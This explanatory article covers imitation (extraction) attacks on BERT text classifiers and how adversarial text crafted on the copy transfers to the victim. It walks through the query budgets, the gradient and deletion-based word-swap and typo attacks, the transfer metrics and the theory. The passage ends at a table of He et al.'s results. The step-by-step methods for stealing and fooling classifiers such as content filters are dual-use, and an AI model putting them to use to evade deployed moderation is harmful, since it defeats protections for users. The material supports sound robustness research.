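# Adversarial text crafted on imitation models and its transfer to victim classifiers

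## How a classifier is imitated, how the copy is attacked, and how transfer is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. Some classifiers sort reviews into positive and negative or news stories by topic, and social media companies use them to flag hateful posts. Owners often run a classifier on their own servers and sell access to it. A customer sends a text and gets back a class, sometimes with a probability for each class. The customer never sees the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine its outputs.

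A small change to a text, such as a synonym or two swapped letters, can change the class that a classifier predicts, even though a human reader would take the text to mean the same thing. Researchers call such an altered text an adversarial example. Adversarial examples are easiest to find with white-box access, which includes the model's weights and gradients (derivatives that measure how the model's error would respond to a small change in each input number). An outsider usually has only black-box access, which means seeing only the outputs. In a direct query attack, the outsider sends many variants of a text to the classifier and keeps the changes that push the output in the wanted direction. Alternatively, the outsider can build an imitation model, search for texts that it misclassifies, and send only those texts to the classifier.

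The model under attack is the victim. A surrogate is any model that the attacker holds and uses to craft adversarial text. A surrogate trained on the victim's outputs is an imitation model. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) used this term for their copies of commercial translation systems in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*; other researchers call such copies extracted or stolen models. An independent surrogate learned the task without any output from the victim. A text crafted on a surrogate has transferred when the victim also misclassifies it.

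The method began with images. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a handwritten-digit classifier on the platform of MetaMind, a company that offered deep learning as a service, and then attacked it using only the labels it returned. They started with 150 digit images and trained a substitute network on the victim's labels. In each of six rounds, they made new images by changing pixels in the directions to which the substitute responded most, asked the victim to label them, and retrained the substitute. The substitute reached only 81.20% accuracy, but the victim misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial images crafted on it. Using logistic regression as the substitute, they achieved misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94% against models on Amazon's and Google's platforms. Text can't be changed in small steps as pixels can,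 so later work on language needed other ways to generate queries.

For text, the attack has three steps: imitate the victim, attack the copy, and test the results on the victim. All three can be illustrated with the film review "this film has a special place in my heart", which *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) uses to illustrate its own attack. Suppose the victim is a sentiment classifier that labels the review positive.

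### Step 1: imitating the victim

The attacker collects texts, sends them to the victim, records the outputs and trains a model on the pairs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, write the training goal as

$$M' = \arg\min_{M' \in H} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathcal{L}(M'(x), y), \qquad y = M(x).$$

Here $M$ is the victim, $D$ is the set of recorded pairs, $H$ is the set of models the attacker could train, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, a number that grows with the mismatch between the copy's output and the victim's. The target $y$ is the victim's output, even when it is wrong, whereas ordinary training would use human labels in the same formula.

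What the loss looks like depends on how much the victim returns. A soft label is the full set of class probabilities, and a hard label is the predicted class alone. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, cover both with one formula, the cross-entropy. Write $v_k(x)$ for the victim's probability for class $k$ and $s_k(x)$ for the copy's. The soft-label loss on a text $x$ is

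$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_{k} v_k(x)\,\log s_k(x).$$

With a hard label, the attacker knows only the winning class $c$, puts 1 in its place and 0 everywhere else, and the sum shrinks to one term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = -\log s_c(x).$$

Suppose the victim rates the review 0.96 positive and 0.04 negative, while the half-trained copy gives 0.80 and 0.20 (invented figures). The soft-label loss is $-0.96\ln 0.80 - 0.04\ln 0.20 \approx 0.28$, and it is lowest when the copy also outputs 0.96. The hard-label loss is $-\ln 0.80 \approx 0.22$, and it keeps falling until the copy outputs 1. A soft label therefore indicates how near the review lies to the victim's boundary between the classes, while a hard label indicates only which side it lies on. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, bound the information in a hard label at $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$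 classes, which is one bit per query for positive and negative.

Attackers usually build the copy from BERT, a language model that Google trained on a large body of unlabelled text and released in 2018. Almost none train a copy from scratch. To turn BERT into a classifier, a developer adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Many victims are fine-tuned BERT models, and an attacker can download the same public BERT and fine-tune it on the victim's outputs.

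*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) showed early on that a classifier can be imitated without any real training data. The victim was the large version of BERT, fine-tuned on SST2, a standard set of labelled phrases and sentences from film reviews. The queries were nonsense strings of words picked at random from a Wikipedia vocabulary. (For one string, which began "cent 1977, preparation", the victim returned 76.54% negative.) They sent 67,349 queries, matching the number of examples in the victim's training set, at an estimated price of $62.35. The resulting copy classified 90.1% of held-out real sentences correctly, against 93.1% for the victim. With queries taken from actual Wikipedia text, most of it also unrelated to films, the copy reached 91.4%. It still reached 91.3% when trained on hard labels only, so withholding the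 probabilities would have given the victim almost no protection.

Sentiment classifiers are easier to copy than models for some other tasks, though. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the copy trained on random queries scored 76.3% against the victim's 85.8%. To get that score, Krishna and colleagues had to build each second sentence by replacing three words of the first. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on random queries failed to converge. Real sentences also work better than random words when queries are scarce. With a tenth of the sentiment query budget, the copy trained on Wikipedia text reached 89.6%, while the copy trained on random words reached 75.9%. Ten times the full budget did not improve the random-word copy, which stayed at 90.1%.

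Much of the copy's ability seems to come from the public model. Krishna and colleagues tested this on finding the answer to a question in a paragraph, scored by F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. A BERT copy scored 86.1 F1 when trained with Wikipedia-based queries and 79.1 with random ones. QANet, a network without BERT's language pretraining, scored 58.9 and 55.9 with the same two kinds of query, but 79.5 when it learned from the victim's answers to real questions. This suggests that nonsense queries teach a copy which labels go with which inputs, and that this is enough only if the copy already represents language well.

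In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021), He, Lyu and colleagues crafted adversarial text on copies of BERT classifiers, then sent it to the victim classifiers.

### Step 2: attacking the copy

The attacker holds the copy and so has white-box access to it. Words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts, so the attacker works with embeddings instead. An embedding is the vector into which a language model converts each token (a word or a piece of a word) before doing any further computation. The attacker feeds in the review, takes the copy's loss on the correct label "positive", and computes the gradient of that loss with respect to each token's embedding. A large gradient means that a small change to that embedding can change the loss a lot.

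Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, tested whether the length of a word's gradient shows how much the word matters. Their BERT classifier had 92.9% accuracy on film-review sentences. A single typo in the word with the largest gradient cut that to 69.0%, compared with 86.1% for a randomly chosen word and 91.7% for the word with the smallest gradient. Their search tries several kinds of typo on the top-ranked word, including swapped letters, neighbouring keys and common misspellings. If none flips the label, it keeps the most damaging one and ranks the words again. Given three seconds per sentence, ten people spotted a lone typo in the top-ranked word in about 16% of sentences. After seven typos, the ranking kept returning to words that were already misspelt and accuracy stopped falling at 53.0%, whereas ten randomly placed typos lowered it to 39.3%.

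Ranking picks the position. To pick the replacement, the attacker can use the same gradient a second time. Let $e$ be the embedding of the current token, $e'$ that of a candidate and $g$ the gradient of the loss at that position. To a first approximation, the swap changes the loss by

$$(e' - e)^{\top} g.$$

The idea goes back to Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who applied it to single characters. Trying every possible change would mean running the model once for each; their estimate scores all of them after one forward pass and one backward pass. Wallace and colleagues used it for tokens and pointed out a shortcut. The current embedding $e$ is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can drop it and rank candidates by $e'^{\top} g$ alone, the replacement embedding times the loss gradient. (The two papers differ in sign. Ebrahimi and colleagues push up the loss on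 the correct label, while Wallace and colleagues push down a loss that they define by the error they want.)

This invented example illustrates the arithmetic with two-dimensional embeddings, although BERT's have 768 dimensions or more. The gradient at the word "special" in the review is $g = (-1.0,\ 0.5)$.

| Token | Embedding | Embedding times gradient | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
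| special (current) | (0.9, 0.2) | −0.80 | 0 |
| dear | (0.8, 0.1) | −0.75 | +0.05 |
| particular | (0.4, 0.3) | −0.25 | +0.55 |
| peculiar | (0.1, 0.6) | +0.20 | +1.00 |

The last two columns rank the candidates in the same order, so dropping $e$ doesn't affect the choice. The attacker wants a high loss on "positive", so "peculiar" ranks first. But the estimate is a linear approximation of the loss around the current embedding, and it can be inaccurate for words whose embeddings are far away. Wallace and colleagues therefore ran the 50 best-scoring candidates through the copy and kept the one with the best actual loss. They reported that checking at least ten was critical to strong results.

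"Peculiar" may also change the meaning, since a film with a peculiar place in someone's heart may not be one they love. An attack that swaps words therefore needs a filter for meaning, which greatly reduces how often the attack succeeds. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they left stop words such as "the" alone. Under those rules, they found adversarial examples with one or two swaps for just 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those their classifier had labelled correctly. Their character edits, which usually leave the text readable, succeeded against a news classifier about 98% of the time.

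TextFooler, the attack of Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, allows more swaps per text and does without gradients. It measures a word's importance by deleting it:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \setminus w),$$

where $F_Y$ is the model's score for the correct label $Y$. (If the deletion alone flips the label, the method adds the rise in the new label's score.) Suppose the copy rates the whole review 0.94 positive, 0.62 without "special", 0.71 without "heart" and 0.93 without "film". The importance scores are 0.32, 0.23 and 0.01, and the search starts with "special". It proceeds as follows:

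1. Gather up to 50 of the nearest synonyms, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
2. Discard those with a different part of speech, and those for which a separate sentence encoder rates the new sentence too far from the old one.
3. If any remaining candidate flips the label, keep the one closest in meaning and stop.
4. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most, and go on to the next word.

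If the method runs out of words to replace before the prediction changes, it returns nothing. On film reviews of about 20 words, Jin and colleagues brought BERT's accuracy from 86.0% down to 11.5% while changing 16.7% of the words. Some of the predictions counted as errors may be correct, because the changes can alter a review's meaning. When human judges labelled a sample of film reviews that the method had altered to fool a different network, their labels for the original and altered versions matched 92% of the time. Part of the remaining 8% is probably noise among the judges, but part of it will be reviews whose meaning did change.

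DeepWordBug, an attack by Gao and colleagues, also needs no gradients and works by misspelling words. It can score a token in several ways. One is to replace the token with the placeholder for unknown words and measure the change in the model's output. Another, the head score, is the output for the text up to and including the token minus the output for the text before it. In the review "this film has a special place in my heart", the head score of "heart" is the output for the whole review minus the output for the review without its last word. The tail score does the same with the text from the token to the end, and a fourth method takes a weighted sum of the head and tail scores. The program then swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts letters in the top-scoring tokens until it reaches a fixed limit on edits, so that "heart" might become "herat". A word-level model that lacks the misspelling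 in its dictionary treats it as an unknown word. BERT splits words missing from its vocabulary into fragments. Sun and colleagues found that it split "inspird" into "ins", "pi" and "rd", which have little to do with "inspire".

The papers do not establish which ranking is best. With up to 30 edits against word-level recurrent networks, Gao and colleagues' tail score lowered accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value across eight datasets, compared with only 16% for gradient ranking. This seems inconsistent with the strong gradient results of Sun and colleagues, but the two studies used different models and typos.

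TextFooler and DeepWordBug don't need gradients, so an attacker could run them directly on the victim, but this takes many queries. TextFooler used 166 per text to attack BERT on the short film reviews and 1,134 on reviews averaging 215 words. The 67,349 queries behind Krishna and colleagues' sentiment copy would cover only about 400 direct attacks on short reviews, while the trained copy can be used to attack any number of texts. TextFooler also relies on confidence scores. If the victim returns only hard labels, deleting a word usually produces no visible change, so TextFooler can't rank the words by importance. A copy outputs probabilities even if it learned from hard labels. But an attacker who searches on the copy finishes without knowing whether the victim's label has flipped.

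### Step 3: testing on the victim

The attacker sends each adversarial text to the victim classifier and compares the returned label with the correct one. If the victim labels the positive review "this film has a special place in my herat" negative, the example has transferred.

Two measures describe the copy as a classifier. Task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a model labels as the dataset does. Agreement, also called fidelity, is the share of ordinary inputs on which surrogate and victim give the same label, whether or not that label is correct. For a surrogate $S$ and a victim $V$, with $S(x)$ and $V(x)$ now standing for the predicted labels,

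$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr[S(x) = y], \qquad \text{agreement} = \Pr[S(x) = V(x)].$$

Jagielski and colleagues observe that agreement with the victim and accuracy conflict as goals whenever the victim makes mistakes, because a copy that agrees perfectly repeats every mistake. They argue that attackers should aim for agreement, because more adversarial examples then transfer to the victim.

In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, the sentiment copy trained on random words agreed with the victim on 92.8% of held-out sentences. The victim's accuracy was 93.1% and the copy's was 90.1%. Because there are only two classes, these three figures determine how often the models were right or wrong together. Both were right on 88.0% of the sentences, only the victim on 5.1% and only the copy on 2.1%, and both were wrong on 4.8%. The copy therefore repeated about 70% of the victim's mistakes (4.8 points out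 of 6.9). This overlap is not necessarily due to imitation, since some reviews are hard for any classifier and two models that learned the task separately would also share many mistakes.

High agreement also does not mean that the attacker has recovered the victim's weights, since, as Biswas and colleagues point out, a network's hidden neurons can be reordered without changing its outputs. Agreement is measured on ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker cares about altered ones, as Jagielski and colleagues note, and it can fall sharply on inputs unlike ordinary data. In the question-answering experiment, the copy trained on Wikipedia-based queries matched the victim at 86.6 F1 on real questions, but at only 59.2 on new queries of the kind it had trained on.

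The other two measures describe the attack. The success rate on the surrogate is the share of attacked inputs that the surrogate misclassifies. The transfer rate is the share of crafted inputs that the victim also misclassifies, so it depends on which crafted inputs are counted. For example, suppose two hypothetical attacks each alter the same 1,000 reviews, all of which both models classify correctly beforehand. The attacker sends every altered review to the victim, including those that failed to fool the surrogate.

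| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews attacked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Copy misclassifies | 800 | 400 |
| Copy and victim both misclassify | 360 | 260 |
| Only the victim misclassifies | 20 | 30 |
| Success rate on the surrogate | 80% | 40% |
| Transfer rate over all inputs | 380 / 1,000 = 38% | 290 / 1,000 = 29% |
| Transfer rate over inputs that fooled the copy | 360 / 800 = 45% | 260 / 400 = 65% |

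Two attacks can rank differently depending on which transfer rate is used. The rate over all inputs estimates how much damage a defender should expect if an attacker sends every adversarial text to the victim. The conditional rate counts only the texts that fool the copy. It is useful to an attacker, who can test texts on the copy, discard the failures, and estimate how often the rest will fool the victim. An attack that rarely fools the copy can still have a high conditional rate, so this rate can be misleading unless the success rate on the copy is reported with it.

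The measured transfer rate also depends on the starting sample. The table uses 1,000 reviews that both models classified correctly before the attack. If a researcher doesn't filter the reviews this way and the victim misclassifies 7% of them unmodified, an attack that changes nothing would have a transfer rate of about 7% over all inputs.

Published studies calculate transfer rates over different sets of examples. Papernot and colleagues reported both a success rate on the substitute and the victim's misclassification rate on the crafted images. He and colleagues define transferability as the victim's misclassification rate on adversarial samples, but this definition doesn't specify whether texts that failed to fool the copy are included. Jin and colleagues tested only texts that had fooled the source model. A convolutional network correctly classified 84.1% of the long film reviews that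 had fooled BERT, so the transfer rate among successful attacks was about 16%. DeepWordBug returns an altered text for every input, whether or not it fools the source model. Gao and colleagues found that such texts cut the accuracy of other recurrent networks from around 90% to between 20% and 50%, so those networks misclassified at least half of them. The two experiments also differ in their models and in how heavily they edited the text, and the published rates alone cannot show how much each difference contributes to the gap in results.

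## Theory: why text that fools a copy can fool the original

If a copy gave the same output as the victim on every text, every adversarial text would transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves this, even for two networks whose internal representations differ. A real copy matches the victim only roughly, and mainly on texts like the queries it was trained on. Researchers have proposed several reasons why adversarial texts still transfer: the two models may respond to the same directions of change, rely on the same fragile cues, or start from the same pretrained weights and vocabulary.

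### Gradient alignment

The simplest case has two linear classifiers. Each computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ from a vector of numbers $x$ and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. The gradient of the score with respect to $x$ is the weight vector $w$, whatever the input. The distance from an input to the decision boundary is $d = |w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|$. Suppose that an input lies on the positive side of both boundaries, at distance 1.0 from each, and that the cosine between the two weight vectors is 0.6. (A cosine of 1 would mean that they point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles.)

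Suppose the surrogate has weights (0.6, 0.8), the victim has weights (1, 0), both have $b = 0$, and an input lies on the positive side of both boundaries at a distance of 1.0 from each. The attacker can see only the surrogate, so they push the input directly against the surrogate's weight vector, which is the shortest route across its boundary. A push of length $t$ brings the input $t$ closer to the surrogate's boundary but only $0.6t$ closer to the victim's. A push just past 1.0 therefore flips the surrogate, but flipping the victim takes a push of about $1.0/0.6 \approx 1.67$.

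| Push | Input | Surrogate's score | Victim's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.50) | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1.1 | (0.34, −0.38) | −0.10 | +0.34 |
| 1.7 | (−0.02, −0.86) | −0.70 | −0.02 |

In general, let the distances be $d_S$ for the surrogate and $d_V$ for the victim, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the weight vectors. After a push of length $t$, the remaining distances are $d_S - t$ and $d_V - t\cos\theta$. Both models misclassify the input when

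$$t > d_S \quad\text{and}\quad t\cos\theta > d_V.$$

If the cosine is zero or negative, no push in this direction flips the victim, however long it is.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the corresponding result for models that are not linear. They treated the victim's loss as approximately linear near the original input. A push of length $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's loss gradient then raises the victim's loss $\ell_V$ by about

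$$\Delta \ell_V \approx \varepsilon \,\|\nabla \ell_V\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is now the angle between the two models' loss gradients. An attacker with white-box access to the victim would gain $\varepsilon\|\nabla \ell_V\|$. The cosine, which they call gradient alignment, is therefore the fraction of the white-box damage that a transferred attack keeps. The other factor, the size of the victim's gradient, has nothing to do with the surrogate. Imitation might improve the alignment, but it can't change the victim's gradients, and a victim with large gradients may be easy to fool even from a mediocre copy.

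Their experiments used handwritten eights and nines and a set of Android apps, some of them malware. Gradient alignment correlated with how much of the white-box error the transferred attacks reproduced. Among models of the same type, the simpler, more strongly regularized ones had smaller gradients and resisted attack better. The simpler models also tended to make better surrogates, and their loss varied less from one training sample to another. If that variation is large, an attack may exploit a quirk of the surrogate's training run that the victim doesn't share. The surrogates in these experiments never used the victim's labels, so the claim that imitation raises alignment is a plausible inference from the theory rather than a tested result.

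Indirect evidence from text suggests that alignment only partly explains transfer. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, studied 63 classifiers of film reviews and news topics. They attacked each one by swapping words for synonyms, then took 500 texts that had fooled it and tested them on the other models. On news, texts crafted on BERT and its close relatives fooled recurrent networks 35.7% of the time, while texts crafted on recurrent networks fooled the BERT family only 19.0% of the time. Alignment, measured as a cosine, is the same in both directions, so it can't produce this gap alone. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT models spread their attention over more words, which makes a few swaps less damaging. Attacks on BERT may also have needed more swaps, which would amount to a larger perturbation.

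The linear formula also ignores curvature. *TRS* (2021) includes it through a number $\beta$, the fastest rate at which a model's loss gradient can change as the input moves. By the usual bound for such functions, a push of length $t$ raises the victim's loss by at least

$$t\,\|\nabla \ell_V\|\cos\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta t^2.$$

The correction is small and the cosine is informative when the victim is smooth, but if its loss curves sharply, the guarantee holds only over a short distance. The paper also proves a lower bound of $C - k\sqrt{1 - s}$ on the probability of transfer, where $s$ is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients on any input, and $C$ and $k$ depend on the separate models. Low alignment does not by itself prevent frequent transfer, because two boundaries can lie very close together even if the gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. *TRS* therefore rules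 out frequent transfer only for models that are also smooth.

### Attacks that stop as soon as the copy flips

Some attacks stop at the first change that flips the copy, which means that $t$ is barely above $d_S$. The condition for transfer then becomes

$$\cos\theta > \frac{d_V}{d_S}.$$

When an input is equally far from the victim's boundary and the copy's, any misalignment makes the attack fail. The attack can succeed only on inputs closer to the victim's boundary than to the copy's. Attacks that stop at the flip should therefore transfer poorly even from a fairly good copy, and attacks that continue past it should do better.

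How far an attack must go past the surrogate's boundary to fool the victim depends on the gap between the two models' boundaries. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured this gap for handwritten digits in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). In the adversarial direction, the surrogate network's boundary was on average 1.64 away from the original image, and the two networks' boundaries were 0.32 apart, so going about a fifth farther than the surrogate's boundary would typically be enough. Their attacks used pushes of up to 5, well beyond that distance. Demontis and colleagues also went past the boundary, choosing attacks that maximize the surrogate's confidence in the wrong answer because these transfer better than minimal ones. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of model stealing, also finds that larger changes generally transfer more easily.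 Gupta and colleagues, however, report that larger changes strengthened their attacks on the source image classifiers without improving transfer. They were trying to force one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error.

The text results in the previous section fit the prediction. DeepWordBug, which keeps editing up to a fixed limit, transferred more often than TextFooler, which stops when the label flips. But the models and the types of edit also differed, so the extra editing may not explain the difference. A better test would be to craft texts on one copy, keep editing some of them after the label flips, and compare how often each group fools the victim. However, each extra edit may change the meaning of the text.

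Low confidence in the correct label on the copy does not guarantee that an altered text will fool the original either. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, argue that the text can sit at a narrow low point in the surrogates' confidence, where nearby texts are much less effective. A slightly different model may have no such low point there. They took this idea from work on images and used it to select texts. Their method beat earlier transfer attacks on four text datasets, but it combines several changes, so this result is only weak evidence that selecting texts this way helps.

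### Agreement and transfer

Two models can agree on ordinary inputs even when their gradients point in different directions. Suppose every favourable review contains both "moving" and "heart", and every unfavourable one contains neither. If the victim relies only on "moving" and the copy only on "heart", they agree on every ordinary review, but the cosine between their weight vectors is 0. An attacker who replaces "heart" flips the copy's prediction but leaves the victim's output unchanged. More queries with ordinary reviews would not show which word the victim uses, even with soft labels, because the two words always appear together. A copy that split its weight evenly between them would align better with the victim, with a cosine of 0.71.

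Queries that contain one of the two words without the other would reveal which one the victim uses. Random strings of words include such queries, so a copy trained on nonsense could in principle agree with the victim less often on real reviews and still be better aligned with it. This is an inference from the toy example. The nonsense queries may also train the copy on kinds of input that no attack would produce.

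Tramèr and colleagues used images to show that two accurate models can be vulnerable to entirely different changes. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and adversarial images transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in each image so that the pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic model can use it to classify perfectly. After retraining on the altered images, each model was still easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one had no effect on the other.

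A guarantee of transfer needs closeness on altered inputs too. Let $m_S(x)$ and $m_V(x)$ be the margins by which the surrogate and the victim favour the correct label, with negative values for errors. If

$$|m_V(x) - m_S(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every text } x,$$

then any altered text with $m_S(x) < -\delta$ must fool the victim. *SentAttack* (2026) relies on an assumption of this kind for text search, where a model converts queries and documents to vectors and ranks the documents by similarity. It assumes that the surrogate's vector and the victim's vector differ by at most $\delta$ for any query or document. For vectors of length 1, the two models' similarity scores then differ by at most $2\delta$. The mathematics is simple, and the difficulty is in the words "any query or document". Training a copy makes it similar to the victim on the queries, and nothing in the proof shows that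 this extends to texts an attacker has altered.

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) makes the same distinction between functionally equivalent extraction, which reproduces the victim's output on every input, and fidelity extraction, which matches it on a chosen distribution. The paper cites an experiment in which an attacker with all the training data and settings reached at most 93.4% agreement with the victim, because training involves chance. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) reports agreement on 10,000 test inputs, agreement on 4,000 random inputs and transfer as separate measurements, as the theory implies they should be.

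### Shared fragile features

Gradient alignment describes what has to be similar, but it doesn't explain why two separately trained models would be. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the cause is in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With the correct label $y$ written as +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

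$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still does after the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Some features are predictive but fragile, meaning that an attack can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards these features as much as any others, so models that learn from similar data tend to pick up similar fragile features. An attack that reverses one of them works on all the models that learned it.

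To test this, they changed training images slightly so that a standard network put each one in a randomly chosen class, then labelled each image with that class. To a human, nearly all the labels looked wrong. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training, so the small changes must have contained real information about the classes. They also trained five network designs on a similar mislabelled set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by attacks transferred from the original network.

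If this account is right, adversarial text crafted on a surrogate should transfer without any queries to the victim, provided the surrogate learned the task from similar data. Imitation can improve transfer because the copy is trained to match the victim's output, so a useful feature is one that predicts the victim's label $V(x)$ instead of $y$. If the victim relies on a cue that most models ignore, and the queries contain that cue, the copy can learn it too. Ilyas and colleagues did not study imitation, so this is again an inference.

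Yuan and colleagues offer the closest evidence from text. They derived word-replacement rules from adversarial texts and found that some of the resulting news articles fooled all 63 models. In one article about the company Nortel, replacing "Networks" with "Web" and "executives" with "administrators" fooled them all. The researchers attribute such failures to training-set biases that all the models had learned. No model had to imitate another for this to happen. But they did not run the relabelling experiment, so they have not shown that the changes contain usable information about the wrong class.

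The account also has critics. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features depend on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, which would make them less strange than they look. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) attribute the fragility to how a network stores its features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and changing one disturbs others. They trained networks on an artificial task, with only the random starting point differing between networks. When the input features were independent, the networks arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing the features raised this to 33%, and correlations strong enough to force nearly identical arrangements raised it to 98%. They also found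 similar arrangements across training runs in image classifiers, but did not test text.

Results are mixed for adversarially trained image models, which learn from altered images, with or without ordinary ones. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that such models kept 48.09% accuracy against attacks from standard surrogates, but only 13.16% against attacks from other adversarially trained models. We would expect this if the training gave them new features in common. But *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended models by robustness and found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transferred. A surrogate's robustness therefore seems less useful for predicting transfer than the features it shares with the victim.

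### Shared pretrained weights and tokenizers

Two classifiers fine-tuned from the same public BERT start with the same embeddings, layers and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Both therefore receive a misspelling such as "inspird" as the same three fragments. If fine-tuning leaves much of the original network in place, they should also respond similarly to these fragments. An attacker gets this similarity by choosing the right public model, even without any answers from the victim. A high transfer rate from a BERT copy to a BERT victim is therefore weak evidence that imitation helped, unless someone also tests a BERT surrogate trained without the victim's answers.

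Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of tokenizers by changing one property of the surrogate at a time. Their baseline was the transfer rate between two versions of the same model with different random starting points. With a greedy attack on news classifiers, changing the tokenization shifted the average transfer rate by 28.6 percentage points from this baseline, more than changing the architecture, the embeddings or the number of layers. Tokenization also had the largest effect on film reviews and with a second attack, although the second attack gave much smaller differences (3.0 points on news).

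The evidence on shared pretraining is harder to interpret. In the same news experiment, surrogates from the BERT family fooled victims from that family 39.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% to 21.6% for other kinds of surrogate. But models in the family also have similar architectures, and they do not all share the same weights or vocabulary. Gupta and colleagues optimized attack strings on two models that process both images and text. The strings seemed to transfer better to other such models built on the same language model, with success rates from 0 to 100%. For images, *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) found that a copy trained from scratch agreed more closely with victims that had also been trained from scratch, but extending this result from agreement to transfer is a guess.

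### Where the argument is weak for text

The linear example assumes that an attacker can push an input any distance in any direction. An attacker who changes words can make only certain jumps, and the synonym and grammar filters remove many of those. The remaining jumps may be long enough for curvature to matter.

Because an attack on text changes only a few words, the overall cosine between surrogate and victim weights can be misleading even for linear models. Suppose a surrogate gives three words the weights (0.8, 0.6, 0). A victim with weights (0, 1, 0) and another with weights (0.75, 0, 0.66) both have a cosine of 0.6 with it. An attacker who may remove one word picks the first, which leaves the first victim's score unchanged but lowers the second's by 0.75. Transfer on text therefore depends on whether the victim relies on the words that the surrogate ranks highest. The Android experiment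 of Demontis and colleagues comes closest to this situation, since each feature was either present or absent and the attacker could add at most 30. Their main findings held there too, which is some reason to expect the theory to apply in a discrete setting.

Low alignment between two models' embedding gradients does not prove that a text attack will fail to transfer. Gupta and colleagues consider two networks that compute the same function, but with one network's internal vectors randomly rotated relative to the other's. A change made directly to one network's vectors would, on average, have no effect in the intended direction if applied to the other's. With 768 dimensions, the cosine between their gradients would typically be about 0.03 in absolute value. Yet any altered text that fools one network would also fool the other, because both give the same output for the same text. If the two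 models' embeddings have different numbers of dimensions, the cosine is undefined, and a researcher would have to compare how much each candidate edit changes the two models' outputs.

If the two models use different tokenizers, they can turn the same misspelling into quite different inputs. A theory that assumes small changes in a shared input space does not predict how similarly the models will respond.

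## Experiments on simulated victims: BERT text classifiers

The theory predicts that some adversarial text will transfer between similar models, but not how much. Researchers can measure this most easily on a simulated victim, a classifier they train themselves and query as if it were someone else's service. They know its training data and accuracy, and can swap in a different model to see what changes. In the basic experiment of this kind, He et al. (2021) fine-tuned BERT on four datasets, trained a copy of each classifier on that classifier's outputs, used the copy to choose typos, and sent the misspelt texts to the original.

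Two of the datasets are for sentiment classification. TP-US contains Trustpilot reviews by American users, scored on a five-point scale, with 22,142 for training. Yelp has about 520,000 training reviews in two classes, negative for one or two stars and positive for four or five. The other two are for topic classification. AG News has about 112,000 news items in four topics, and Blog has 7,098 blog posts in ten topics.

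### Copying the four classifiers

The attacker receives soft labels and fine-tunes the same public BERT that the victim started from. He et al. tried three sources of queries: the victim's own training texts without their labels, Amazon product reviews, and news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. They set the number of queries as a multiple of the victim's training set size, so 1x means 7,098 queries for Blog and 520,000 for Yelp. The table gives each copy's percentage accuracy on the victim's test set.

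| Queries | TP-US | Yelp | AG News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Victim) | 85.5 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| Victim's own texts, 1x | 86.5 | 95.7 | 94.5 | 96.8 |
| Reviews, 0.1x | 80.0 | 92.4 | 86.6 | 36.8 |
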